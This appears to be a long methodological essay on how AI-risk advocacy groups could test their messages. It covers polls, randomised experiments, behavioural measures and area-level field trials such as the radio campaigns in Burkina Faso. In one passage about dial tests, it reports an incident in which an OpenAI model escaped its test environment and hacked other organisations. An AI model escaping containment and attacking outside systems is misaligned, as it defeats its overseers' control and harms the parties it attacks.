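An organisation that still suspects viewers are answering to please it can measure how much this affects the results. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) proposed deliberately telling participants which response the researchers expect. For an AI film, the organisation would tell some viewers that it expects the film to make them more worried, and others that it expects the opposite. If the two groups' answers differ by two points and the film's measured effect is ten, politeness can't account for much of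 that effect.

Losing participants can also spoil a randomised experiment, because random assignment makes the groups alike only at the start. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine reading questions right. That removed 3 per cent of the Doomsday group and 19 per cent of one of the groups that read about language models. Those who remained in the second group were probably more patient readers than those who remained in the first, so comparing the groups' answers would mix the effect of the articles with differences between the people. It is safest to exclude people only for what they did before seeing the message.

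Paying participants can also exaggerate a message's effect. They read to the end because their fee depends on it, whereas most people who see the same article online scroll past. These experiments therefore estimate the message's effect on people who take it in. Letting participants skip a video makes the estimate more realistic. The evaluator then estimates the intention-to-treat effect by comparing everyone assigned to the video with everyone assigned to something else, whether or not they watched.

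### What the comparison group sees

The size of an effect can depend heavily on the comparison used to measure it. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), published by a University of Michigan team in the autumn of 2026, demonstrates this unusually clearly. The team built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives after a policy failure. A participant describes her circumstances, the AI supplies an opening, and as she writes it suggests how her sentences might continue. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding that lead to a 14-month wait for a specialist. The other, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

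Both experiments had two comparison groups. One read a ready-made story on the same subject, and the other used the same writing system on an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

| Effect of co-writing a personal story | Against a ready-made story | Against irrelevant writing |
|---|---|---|
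| Science funding: how close the risk feels | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Satellites: how close the risk feels | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellites: policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The effect on how close the risk felt more than doubles from one column to the other, although both columns use the same answers from the same people. Both are correct, but the right-hand column compares the system with no message on the subject, while the left-hand column compares it with a story that anyone could print on a leaflet. An advocacy group deciding whether to make a film at all needs the comparison with no message, while a group that already has a decent two-minute explainer needs the comparison with the story and may find that the film adds little.

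Making the risk feel close changed policy attitudes substantially for satellites but only slightly for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites. They couldn't prove this because the two experiments differed in other ways, but in the science experiment the effect on attitudes was concentrated among people who knew little about the subject. If the same holds for AI risk, messages should have been more persuasive in early 2023, when few people had heard the argument, than they are now, and organisations shouldn't rely on old tests.

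### Whether the change lasts

All the AI studies above measured opinion within minutes or hours of the message. That is too soon to tell whether people have really changed their minds or the idea is just fresh in their memory. Any vote or contact with a lawmaker usually comes weeks later.

Political scientists have much better evidence on election advertising. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Over 29 weeks, they showed 34,000 people either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance. People had just watched the advertisements when these effects were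 measured, so the effects were probably at their largest.

Single experiments were unreliable. The estimated effect of one advertisement in May was nearly half a point in the wrong direction. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* reports the study's highest estimate as 0.43 points in the intended direction, for an advertisement in the last week of the campaign. Either result alone could have suggested a theory about what works. Across all 59 experiments, though, the estimates varied hardly more than they would by chance, and it made little difference whether an advertisement attacked or praised, or who watched it. An AI group that tests five videos on a few hundred people each and spends its budget on the winner may well be choosing a video that did best by luck.

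Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, studied real campaigns, where nobody pays voters to listen. They combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own, and their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Campaigns did persuade some voters when they contacted them long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but according to PoliSciData's summary, that effect tended to decay. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) describe an emerging consensus that persuasive effects are limited and "dissipate rapidly over time".

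It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Voters choosing a president have party loyalties and hear from both sides every day, and most people have thought less about superintelligence than about the candidates. In the Existential Risk Observatory's studies, concern rose by 7 to 15 per cent of the length of the scale, while the average election advertisement moved ratings by about 1 per cent of theirs. Opinions about AI may really be that much easier to change, or the articles may seem more effective than they were because there was no control group. A survey taken the same afternoon is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

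A second survey some weeks later can show whether a change in belief lasts, provided that it includes the control group. Suppose that straight after a film 40 per cent of viewers call AI a serious threat, against 30 per cent of the control group. Four weeks later, the viewers' figure has fallen to 37 per cent, while news coverage has raised the control group's to 34. The film's effect has therefore shrunk from ten points to three. An evaluator who resurveyed only the viewers would compare their 37 per cent with the control group's original 30 and report that seven of the ten points had lasted.

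Fading matters a great deal for an organisation that needs voters to still care when a bill comes up, but less if the film ends by asking people to sign something that evening. Link 3 covers testing messages by what people do.

### A test an organisation could run

Such tests are practical for campaigners. Hewitt et al. (2024) analysed an archive of randomised advertising tests that the company Swayable had run for political campaigns. Swayable's clients included candidates in 20 of the 36 most closely contested House races of 2022. MIRI's film, about which rcc and other commenters made very different predictions, would be well suited to the same kind of test.

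Before recruiting anyone, MIRI would pre-register the test by publishing the main outcome it will measure and the analysis it plans. The outcome could be the average answer, four weeks later, to "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction in the next 50 years?" Committing to one outcome stops an organisation from measuring ten and reporting only the one that changed. MIRI should ask people how likely they think extinction is, not whether the film changed their view.

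A survey company would then recruit a few thousand adults for a study of "current issues" and put the AI question among others about crime, rents and pandemics. Participants may notice who made the film, but they shouldn't learn until the end that the same organisation is paying for the survey. Asking both groups the AI question once before the film makes the estimate more precise, because the analysis can allow for where each person started. The evidence that this early question does no harm is thinner than many researchers assume. According to *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments*, it rests on six experiments, all with fairly professional survey-takers. A cautious organisation could ask the question a week before the film.

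Researchers then randomly assign participants to watch either the film or an unrelated one of the same length, and everyone can skip. If money allows, a third group reads a one-page text making the same case, which would show whether the film was worth its cost. Immediately afterwards, both film groups answer the questions about current issues again. Those who saw the film also explain in their own words why superintelligence might lead to extinction, which would show whether rcc is right to worry that newcomers learn only that extinction is bad.

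Four weeks later, the survey company invites everyone to a follow-up survey with a different title. MIRI checks that similar shares of both groups returned, then compares everyone assigned to the film with everyone assigned to the unrelated one. One of the other questions should cover a danger that isn't in the film, such as an asteroid. If viewers rate that danger higher too, the film has made them more pessimistic in general or more willing to choose high numbers. Another question should cover harms AI already causes, to test whether talk of extinction reduces concern about them.

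The result is an effect per person shown the film, so the effect on a whole constituency also depends on link 1. If the film adds two percentage points to the share of people who call AI a serious threat after four weeks, and reaches 12 per cent of adults in a constituency, it raises that share across the constituency by about a quarter of a percentage point. An ordinary poll could not detect a change that small. A better film might double the figure, but so would showing this one to twice as many people, or to people whose views it changes twice as much. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, a brief for campaigners by Kalla and Broockman, gives an example of the last approach. The canvassing group Working America used early experiments to find which voters its conversations could persuade, and those voters stayed persuadable until election day. In one state, choosing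 whom to visit on that basis gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls, experience and intuition.

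## Testing whether concern becomes priority and action

A voter can agree that AI companies should prove their systems safe but still care more about health care, vote for a candidate who opposes regulating AI and never write to anyone about it. Pollsters usually measure only agreement, because that takes a single question, and campaigners then quote the result as if people who agree will also prioritise the issue, vote on it and write letters about it.

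Testing link 3, from concern to priority and action, therefore requires separate measures of whether people agree with a policy, how important the issue is to them compared with other issues (its salience), whether it changes their vote, and whether they will give time or money to it.

### How wording produces a majority

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June and found that support for regulating AI varied with the form of the question. Between 82 and 86 per cent agreed with statements such as a call for a guaranteed off switch on the most powerful systems. When voters were asked to support or oppose a single proposal, such as safety testing before release, 59 to 71 per cent supported it. When they had to choose between stricter and looser oversight, 62 to 78 per cent chose stricter.

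The policies differed too, so the form of the question can't explain the whole gap. But some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, and an off switch sounds as if it has no drawbacks. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) summarises an Ipsos poll from March 2026 that campaigners on either side could quote selectively. In it, 66 per cent agreed that AI development needs to slow down, and 76 per cent felt that people need to keep up with its advance.

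A forced choice reveals more about people's preferences, but the result depends heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a ban and an alternative, testing two kinds of ban against two different alternatives each.

| Ban on offer | Alternative | Share choosing the ban |
|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% |
| AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
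| Data centres in the voter's area | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% |
| Data centres in the voter's area | Data centres with AI safety rules | 38% |

These figures give context for a later, much-quoted poll on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause on other advanced development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters, and Common Dreams reported that 68 per cent supported the proposal and 25 per cent opposed it. Among Republicans, 63 per cent supported it.

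Many of those supporters might have preferred mandatory standards if the pollster had offered them. Nobody can use the June survey to work out how many, because the two proposals differ and a summer of alarming news came between the polls. The 68 per cent is decent evidence that most voters would accept such a law, but not that they would choose it over a milder one.

The sponsor of a poll also matters, even if everyone is honest, because the sponsor chooses the questions and which results to headline. According to the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), the institute exists partly to teach the public about the "urgent need" for oversight of AI, and it has a sister organisation that campaigns. The institute does publish the full wording of its questions, and it had another pollster, YouGov, repeat some of them in 2023, with similar results. That is reassuring about the institute's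 sample, but YouGov used identical wording, so the repeat couldn't reveal any slant in the questions. A stronger check would be to have an industry group write its own version of each question, then give each version to a random half of the sample. The gap between the halves would measure how much the wording matters.

Questions that leave out drawbacks can also raise agreement. In a September 2025 poll for Demand Progress, an advocacy group, 79 per cent wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, while 57 per cent wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress", according to the group's *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025). But other pollsters have mentioned slower progress and still found very large majorities. In a Gallup poll, 80 per cent favoured putting safety first even if AI developed more slowly, according to Demand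 Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* (2025). Many people seem not to see slower AI as a drawback, which would make it a poor test of how firm their support is. A more demanding question would name something they would miss, such as a cheaper service or a new employer in their town.

### Where AI ranks

Polls that ask only about AI can make it seem a higher priority for voters than it is. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 91 per cent of adults considered guardrails on AI important. In October the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important in their vote. Thirty-five per cent included AI, compared with 85 per cent for the economy, 84 for the cost of living, 69 for health care and 64 for the war with Iran.

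Those percentages add up to far more than 100, so people could evidently name several issues, and even 35 per cent may overstate how often AI decides a vote. Gallup asks a stricter question, without a list of answers: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" This can understate concern, because an issue that everybody ranks second barely registers. An evaluator who uses both kinds of question can distinguish an issue that many people care about somewhat from one that a few people care about most.

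Salience may also explain some apparent scepticism about AI risk. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 26 per cent disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed, 36 per cent wrote that other priorities mattered more, and 23 per cent denied that AI would cause extinction. A film that makes extinction seem more likely may not persuade someone who thinks climate change is more urgent.

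To measure salience in an experiment like the one proposed for MIRI's film, researchers could ask viewers and the control group to divide 100 points among ten national problems. The total is fixed, so AI can gain points only if another problem loses them.

In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters in November. Only 6 per cent picked AI or data centres, while 93 per cent picked inflation and the cost of living. They answered months before the autumn's news, but an advocate who brought them an 86 per cent poll that spring was talking to people who mostly thought the issue wouldn't decide elections.

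### Whether anyone votes on it

Some pollsters ask about votes directly. Demand Progress asked how voters would react if a Democrat in Congress wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Common Dreams (2025) reported that 61 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of independents said they would be less likely to support the politician. The same kind of question gave misleading answers in Alabama, where Roy Moore's supporters apparently used it to restate their support. Someone who dislikes the AI proposal can answer "less likely" to show it, then vote for the same Democrat as always.

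Political scientists have a better method, the conjoint experiment. Respondents see pairs of invented candidates and pick one from each pair. The candidates' parties and their positions on issues such as taxes, abortion and AI vary at random. Suppose that when two candidates differ on AI, the one who would regulate it wins 53 per cent of the time. The position then gives a candidate a six-point margin, averaged over party and the other positions. Respondents never have to explain their choices, so the method doesn't depend on their insight into their own motives.

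Even so, participants in a conjoint experiment see where each candidate stands, which voters in a real election may not know. In July 2026, 51 per cent of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Voters who can't tell the parties apart on AI, or who dislike both positions, have no easy way to vote on the issue, however worried they are.

### Message tests and stated responses

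Advocates disagree about whether to talk about extinction or about harms people can already see. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues firmly against talking about extinction. The study tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

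This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly, but it only compares messages with one another. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to rank last even if all 18 messages would get people to protest. The top-ranked theme, likewise, might not lead anyone to act.

Trippenbach and colleagues recorded which messages respondents judged compelling, but did not give them a petition to sign or count who contacted a representative. They nevertheless present the results as showing which messages would make people most likely to take those actions. The research on perceived persuasiveness in the previous section gives reason to doubt that people's opinions of messages predict even which message changes beliefs.

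Participants in the same study's focus groups cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the threat to their own work with political action and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. People may therefore be slow to act politically on the theme they found most compelling.

Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Better-written messages about extinction might also have scored higher.

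Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not produced mass mobilisation. But ten months later, tens of thousands of people signed up to Pause AI within days, amid news about the risk of extinction. They are still a tiny part of the population, and many may have joined because of the hacking incidents rather than the talk of extinction. Even so, joining a group is closer to the outcome that matters than choosing an answer in a survey.

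Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) favours combining present and future harms. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to record their moment-to-moment reactions as they follow a script. Engagious ran two rounds in July and August with groups of conservative and liberal men and women. It recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covering an emerging problem, then catastrophe, and ending with specific regulations.

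In the first round, the script relied on warnings from technology executives, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second script replaced these warnings with an emerging problem, an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Participants then stopped dismissing the future risks as fearmongering.

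Engagious calls this a sizable persuasive effect, but it gives no sample size, and the incident wasn't the only change between rounds. The second script also dropped a weak argument about AI making people dumber and acknowledged that the danger sounds like Hollywood. Engagious also didn't test its sequence against another. It already expected that present harms should come first, and it reports no script that opened with catastrophe. Its conclusion about order is a reasonable guess that someone could test by randomly assigning people to hear the same passages in different orders.

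In the first round, participants supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. If that holds more widely, majority support for AI regulation is poor evidence that people have accepted the arguments about extinction, and a campaign could make people much more worried without changing their support for regulation.

Both tests can help an organisation discard weak scripts cheaply, but neither measured action, so they can't show which script will get many people to email Congress.

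### From intention to behaviour

People often fail to do what they intend. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing intentions. On average, intentions moved by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, so even in these experiments the effect on behaviour was only about half the effect on intentions.

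Films about meat are a useful comparison for AI campaigns because they also ask viewers to act on an argument about a large and distant harm. Trippenbach and colleagues list the documentary *Cowspiracy* among films that have mobilised the public. The title of the study they cite, *Ninety minutes to reduce one's intention to eat meat*, refers to people's intentions, which may not change what they eat.

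*Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat and Animal Products* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) reports three randomised experiments on a film that gave health, environmental and animal welfare reasons for eating less meat. The film substantially increased people's intentions to cut down, so an evaluator who measured only intentions would have called it a success. But when the researchers took care to avoid prompting flattering answers and asked people later what they had eaten, those who saw the film reported eating as much meat as those who hadn't.

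That study still relied on people's reports of their meals. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) used receipts instead. They randomly assigned university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a related video and then had a 50-minute discussion. Among students who had studied meat, the share of campus food purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while the charity group's share stayed at 52 per cent.

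Arguments can therefore change behaviour, though the video may have contributed little. In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), all the students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, and half also watched a film with footage of factory farms. The film had no detectable effect on their opinions, pledges or purchases. The purchase data covered only 113 students, too few to rule out a modest effect. Still, an AI risk group choosing between another film and a programme of local discussions has some reason to test the discussions.

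### The votes against data centres

Many Americans acted on an issue related to AI in November 2026. On election day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

An AI risk organisation might want to count this as success at link 3, but opponents mostly gave reasons other than AI risk. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* describes a poll in which 18 per cent gave water as their main objection, 18 per cent energy use, 14 per cent wider environmental harm and 14 per cent negative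 views of AI itself, which could mean anything from worry about lost jobs to fear of extinction. The organisers' history also points to environmental concerns. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, called for a national moratorium in October 2025, when, its policy director told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), most people dismissed the idea out of hand.

Politicians also treated the two issues differently. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that midterm candidates from both parties took up pauses on data centres, while likely Democratic presidential contenders avoided committing to Sanders's proposed pause on AI.

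Some evidence points the other way. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a local ban fell by 19 points when the data centre came with rules for its AI systems. The rules covered security, extreme risks and worker retraining but not water or electricity bills, so they shouldn't have mattered to voters who cared only about those two. Perhaps worries about AI influence people more than their stated reasons suggest, or perhaps the word "guardrails" makes any project sound better.

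A ballot measure also makes action unusually easy. People who came to vote because of grocery prices find the question on the same ballot and can answer it in a few seconds. AI doesn't have to matter more to them than the economy, as it would in a choice between two candidates. The votes therefore show that an issue of moderate importance to voters can win when it has its own ballot question, which is useful to a group deciding between local referendums and congressional races.

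An organisation could properly test voters' motives in the next round of ballot measures. Ballots are secret, but officials publish results by precinct, so the organisation could randomly assign precincts to receive a leaflet about water and bills, a leaflet about losing control of AI, or no leaflet. If precincts that got the AI leaflet voted against the data centre more often than those that got none, concern about AI would have changed votes.

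### Putting an action inside the experiment

Most organisations can't wait for a referendum, but they can give participants in an experiment a real political action to take. After watching either the AI risk film or an unrelated one, every participant sees the same page inviting them to email their representative in support of mandatory safety testing. Each person gets an individual link, so the researchers can record who opens the form, which shows interest, and who sends the email, which counts as action. The emails should go to the representatives, because only pretending to send them would be dishonest and would waste them.

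Actions are rare, so the experiment has to be large. In the Siliconversations example, at least 2.5 per cent of viewers emailed, and those viewers had chosen to watch. Suppose that 1 per cent of the control group would email anyway, and that the film doubles this to 2 per cent. Researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. To settle the argument over themes, they could compare a message about jobs, one about children, one about extinction and no message at all, which would take about 9,200 people. At the rate Wilson paid for his three-minute pilot, that would cost roughly $14,500.

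The researchers should also read the emails people send. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that campaigns on immediate harms could stop at shallow measures such as age restrictions on chatbots. If readers of the message about children send twice as many emails, but most of them delete the suggested text and ask for parental controls, the message has not built support for the policy the organisation wants.

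Donations can measure both action and priority. Researchers give every participant a $2 bonus and let them keep it or split it among several charities, including a food bank, a climate group and one working on AI risk. A film that makes people more generous in general will raise donations to every charity, while one that raises the priority of AI will shift money towards the AI charity. People spend a windfall more freely than their wages, so the amounts are a poor guide to what a fundraising appeal would bring in, but the comparison between groups of participants is still fair.

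Attending a meeting takes up an evening, so attendance is a more demanding measure, and it suits an organisation with a large mailing list. The organisation randomly divides its list, sends each part a different video with an invitation to the same public meeting, and checks names at the door. It then estimates the intention-to-treat effect, which includes people who never opened the email. If they were left out, a video that drove away all but the most committed people could appear more effective.

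An organisation that runs several such tests can also find out how far to trust stated intentions. Before offering participants the chance to email their representative, it can ask a random half how likely they are to do so. It should ask only half because the question may prompt people to act. If the messages that raise intentions the most also produce the most emails, the organisation can use cheaper surveys to screen messages early on. If they don't, it should stop choosing messages based on stated intentions.

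## Testing whether a whole campaign moves a population

When an organisation releases a film to the public, most people will never see it, some will half-watch it, and some who see it will talk to others who haven't. A test on paid participants therefore can't show what the release will do. A field trial measures the combined result by comparing places that get a campaign with places that don't, which tests links 1 to 3 together. It counts everyone who lives in both, whether or not they encountered the message.

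A radio station can't choose which households in its range receive a broadcast, so researchers randomly assign whole areas instead of households. Some of the best examples come from rural Burkina Faso, where community radio stations have a short range and few villagers watch television.

### Two radio trials in Burkina Faso

Development Media International (DMI), a nonprofit that runs health campaigns on radio and television, ran a radio campaign to reduce deaths among young children. *Effect of a mass radio campaign on family behaviours and child survival* (Sarrassat, Meda and colleagues, 2018) evaluated the campaign in 14 areas, each with its own station. The researchers paired the areas and randomly chose one from each pair to receive the campaign. From March 2012 to January 2015, stations in the seven chosen areas broadcast one-minute spots about ten times a day and two-hour programmes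 five days a week. Many of these broadcasts urged parents to take sick children to a clinic.

In the areas with the campaign, the death rate among children between one month and five years old fell by 32 per cent, from 125.1 to 85.1 per 1,000 live births. In the seven areas without it, the rate fell by 37 per cent, from 93.3 to 58.5. The government had handed out free bed nets and introduced new vaccines, which probably reduced deaths in all the areas. A before-and-after comparison of the campaign areas alone would have made the campaign look very effective. After adjusting for differences between the areas, Sarrassat and colleagues estimated that the risk of death with the campaign was 1.00 times the risk without it, which means no effect.

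The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.82 to 1.22, so the campaign could have prevented almost a fifth of deaths. With only 14 areas, random assignment produced quite different groups. Families in the campaign areas typically lived 6.3 kilometres from a health facility, compared with 2.5 kilometres in the others. Death rates also varied between areas about twice as much as the researchers had assumed when planning the trial. One station raised its signal above the legal limit, and by the end 37 per cent of women in a neighbouring comparison area were listening to it.

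Clinic records gave a more encouraging result. Sarrassat and colleagues analysed them with an interrupted time series, which uses many readings from before a campaign to estimate the existing trend and seasonal pattern. The method projects these forward and treats the gap between the projection and what happened as the campaign's effect. Used alone, it can't separate the campaign's effect from that of anything else that began in the same month, but the comparison areas helped to rule out national changes. The campaign appeared to raise consultations for young children by 35 per cent in the first year, 20 per cent in the second and 16 per cent in the third.

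This result depends on the statistical model. When Sarrassat and colleagues reduced each area's records to a single figure per year, they found no clear difference between the groups. Even if the increase in visits was real, it might not have saved many lives, because parents may mostly have brought in children with mild illnesses and the clinics often gave poor care.

DMI's next trial, on contraception, avoided several of these problems. Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2026), in *Mass Media and Contraception Use*, paired 16 stations by how many local women already used modern contraception, then randomly chose one from each pair to run the campaign. They surveyed nobody in places where the stations' signals overlapped, and chose 7,515 women in a way that made the areas more alike in education, access to radio and distance from a clinic. The campaign ran ten spots a day and three hour-long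 phone-in programmes a week for two and a half years.

At the end, 29.5 per cent of women in the comparison areas used modern contraception, and the figure was 5.1 percentage points higher in the campaign areas. Before the campaign, the figure had been 23 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the campaign areas before and after would have attributed a rise of more than 11 points to the campaign, but over half of that rise would have happened anyway.

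Ordinary formulas exaggerate the certainty of results from as few as sixteen areas, so both trials used a correction called the wild bootstrap. It randomly flips the direction of the unexplained differences between areas, thousands of times, to estimate how often chance alone would produce an effect as large as the one observed. In the contraception trial, this happened about one time in a hundred.

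Glennerster and colleagues also ran a second experiment inside the first, offering solar-powered radios to women in a random half of the households that had none. In campaign areas, women assigned a radio were 5.3 percentage points more likely to use contraception than those who weren't. This supports the main result without relying on the comparison between stations. In areas without the campaign, however, women assigned a radio were 4.6 points less likely to use contraception. Glennerster and colleagues suspect that ordinary programmes, including call-in shows where listeners condemned family planning, pressured women to conform. Hearing more about a subject can therefore move people the wrong way, depending on what they hear.

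One of the three researchers works for DMI, which is a reason for some caution. But the researchers named their main outcome in advance, and government records from 838 health centres also showed an increase in contraceptives distributed.

### How many people and areas a trial needs

Most AI risk organisations couldn't afford a campaign that intense, and weaker campaigns need much larger trials. Suppose that 50 per cent of people call AI a serious threat, and an organisation wants to detect a rise to 52 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if the campaign does nothing, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If it could randomise individuals, the number of people it would need in each group is

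n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. With 0.50 and 0.52, n is about 9,800. Two points is then the trial's minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study of that size would probably find.

Randomising areas raises the number because neighbours resemble each other. They read the same local paper and work for the same employers, so the two-hundredth interview in a town adds less information than the first. The intra-area correlation measures this resemblance on a scale from 0, where neighbours are no more alike than strangers, to 1, where everyone in an area gives the same answer. With m interviews per area and a correlation of ρ, the sample has to grow by a factor of

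1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 200 interviews per area and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 2.99, so the trial needs about 29,300 people in each group, or 147 areas. Even with 1,000 interviews per area, the trial would need 108 areas in each group, and no number of interviews per area could bring that below 98.

These figures assume that the campaign moves the average resident by two points. If the film moves its viewers by two points but reaches only one person in ten, the population average moves by 0.2 points. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect a tenth as large needs a sample a hundred times as big. The test would then need about 2.9 million people in each group, spread over about 14,700 areas, but the United States has only about 3,100 counties.

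An organisation can reduce these numbers by concentrating its spending. If it reaches 60 per cent of residents in a few places instead of 10 per cent in many, the effect on the population is 1.2 points and the trial needs about 410 areas in each group. Interviewing the same people before the campaign also helps. If earlier answers and area averages both correlate at 0.8 with the later ones, the trial needs about 150 areas in each group.

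The Burkina Faso contraception trial could use just eight areas per group because it was designed to detect a much larger effect. At a correlation of 0.01, the formulas give about 16 areas per group for a rise of 5.1 points. Careful matching and adjusting for earlier differences can make up for a shortfall of about eight areas per group, but not for one of several thousand areas.

An organisation that can't meet these requirements shouldn't run a small trial instead. If it finds no effect, it will learn almost nothing. If it finds a significant effect, the estimate will probably be much too high, because in a small trial only exaggerated estimates are large enough to stand out from chance.

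### Staggering the start

Campaigners often dislike leaving half the country out. In a stepped-wedge design, every area eventually gets the campaign, in random order, and the areas still waiting serve as the comparison.

Political scientists did something close to this with Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, during his 2006 re-election campaign. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes the study as the first large-scale experiment with paid political advertising. Perry's campaign put about $2 million of television and radio advertising under experimental control. *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, explains the design. In 18 of the state's 20 media markets, the researchers randomly varied the amount of television airtime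 and when the advertisements started within a three-week period in January. Every day, interviewers phoned a random selection of voters in each market and asked about the candidates without mentioning the advertisements.

Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the television advertisements aired. In the week after, the effect was −0.17 points, which is close to zero. The radio advertisements had no significant effect.

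The researchers could see this rapid decline because they interviewed people every day and staggered the advertising. A single poll taken while the advertisements were running would have made the campaign look successful. At full volume, television cost about $3 million a week, and J-PAL calculates that moving 5 per cent of 14 million voters at that price costs less than $5 a vote. That would be good value if the election were the next day, but the effect faded quickly and Perry's primary was not until March.

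The effects of advertising may last longer when it is part of a larger campaign. *Testing Overall and Synergistic Campaign Effects in a Partisan Statewide Election* reports a field experiment on several kinds of outreach in the 2014 race for governor of Texas. It found that the campaign as a whole and the combination of methods both had some lasting effects on voters' attitudes to the candidate, but smaller effects on whether people voted. An AI risk group that runs advertisements, local meetings and letters together should therefore test their combined effect as well as the effect of each.

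A stepped-wedge trial is poor at measuring long-term effects because, once the last area has started, no areas are left for comparison. It can also mislead if an area's response changes over time. When advertisements lose their effect after a week, as they did in Texas, an analysis that treats every area as "on" from its start date will average the strong first week with later weeks when the advertisements had no effect.

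### Randomising the week

Randomising by area doesn't work for testing something that the whole country can read on the same morning. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White randomised time instead. They spent almost five years persuading 48 mostly small American news outlets to help. For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to publish articles on one subject, such as immigration or climate, at the same time. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to have similar news, and randomly chose one for publication. In the other week, the outlets carried on as usual.

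After 35 such pairs of weeks, the researchers found that the articles increased Twitter posts about the wider policy area by 19.4 per cent on the first day. Over the whole week, the articles produced about 13,000 extra posts, an increase of 10.4 per cent, which is large for a handful of small outlets. The researchers report this increase as 62.7 per cent because they compare the week's extra posts with an average day's volume. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the view taken in the articles.

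The effect had disappeared by about the sixth day. This also matters for the design, because if people had kept posting for a month, the effect would have carried over into a comparison week that came after a publication week.

People can post about a subject without changing their minds about it. King later worked on four experiments with Focus Online, a large German news site, covering crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity, with between 3,251 and 4,296 people in each. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of accurate and false stories. The choice of story had a large effect on readers' factual beliefs but roughly none on their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term. An article about AI incidents might similarly teach readers what happened and get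 them talking without increasing their support for regulation.

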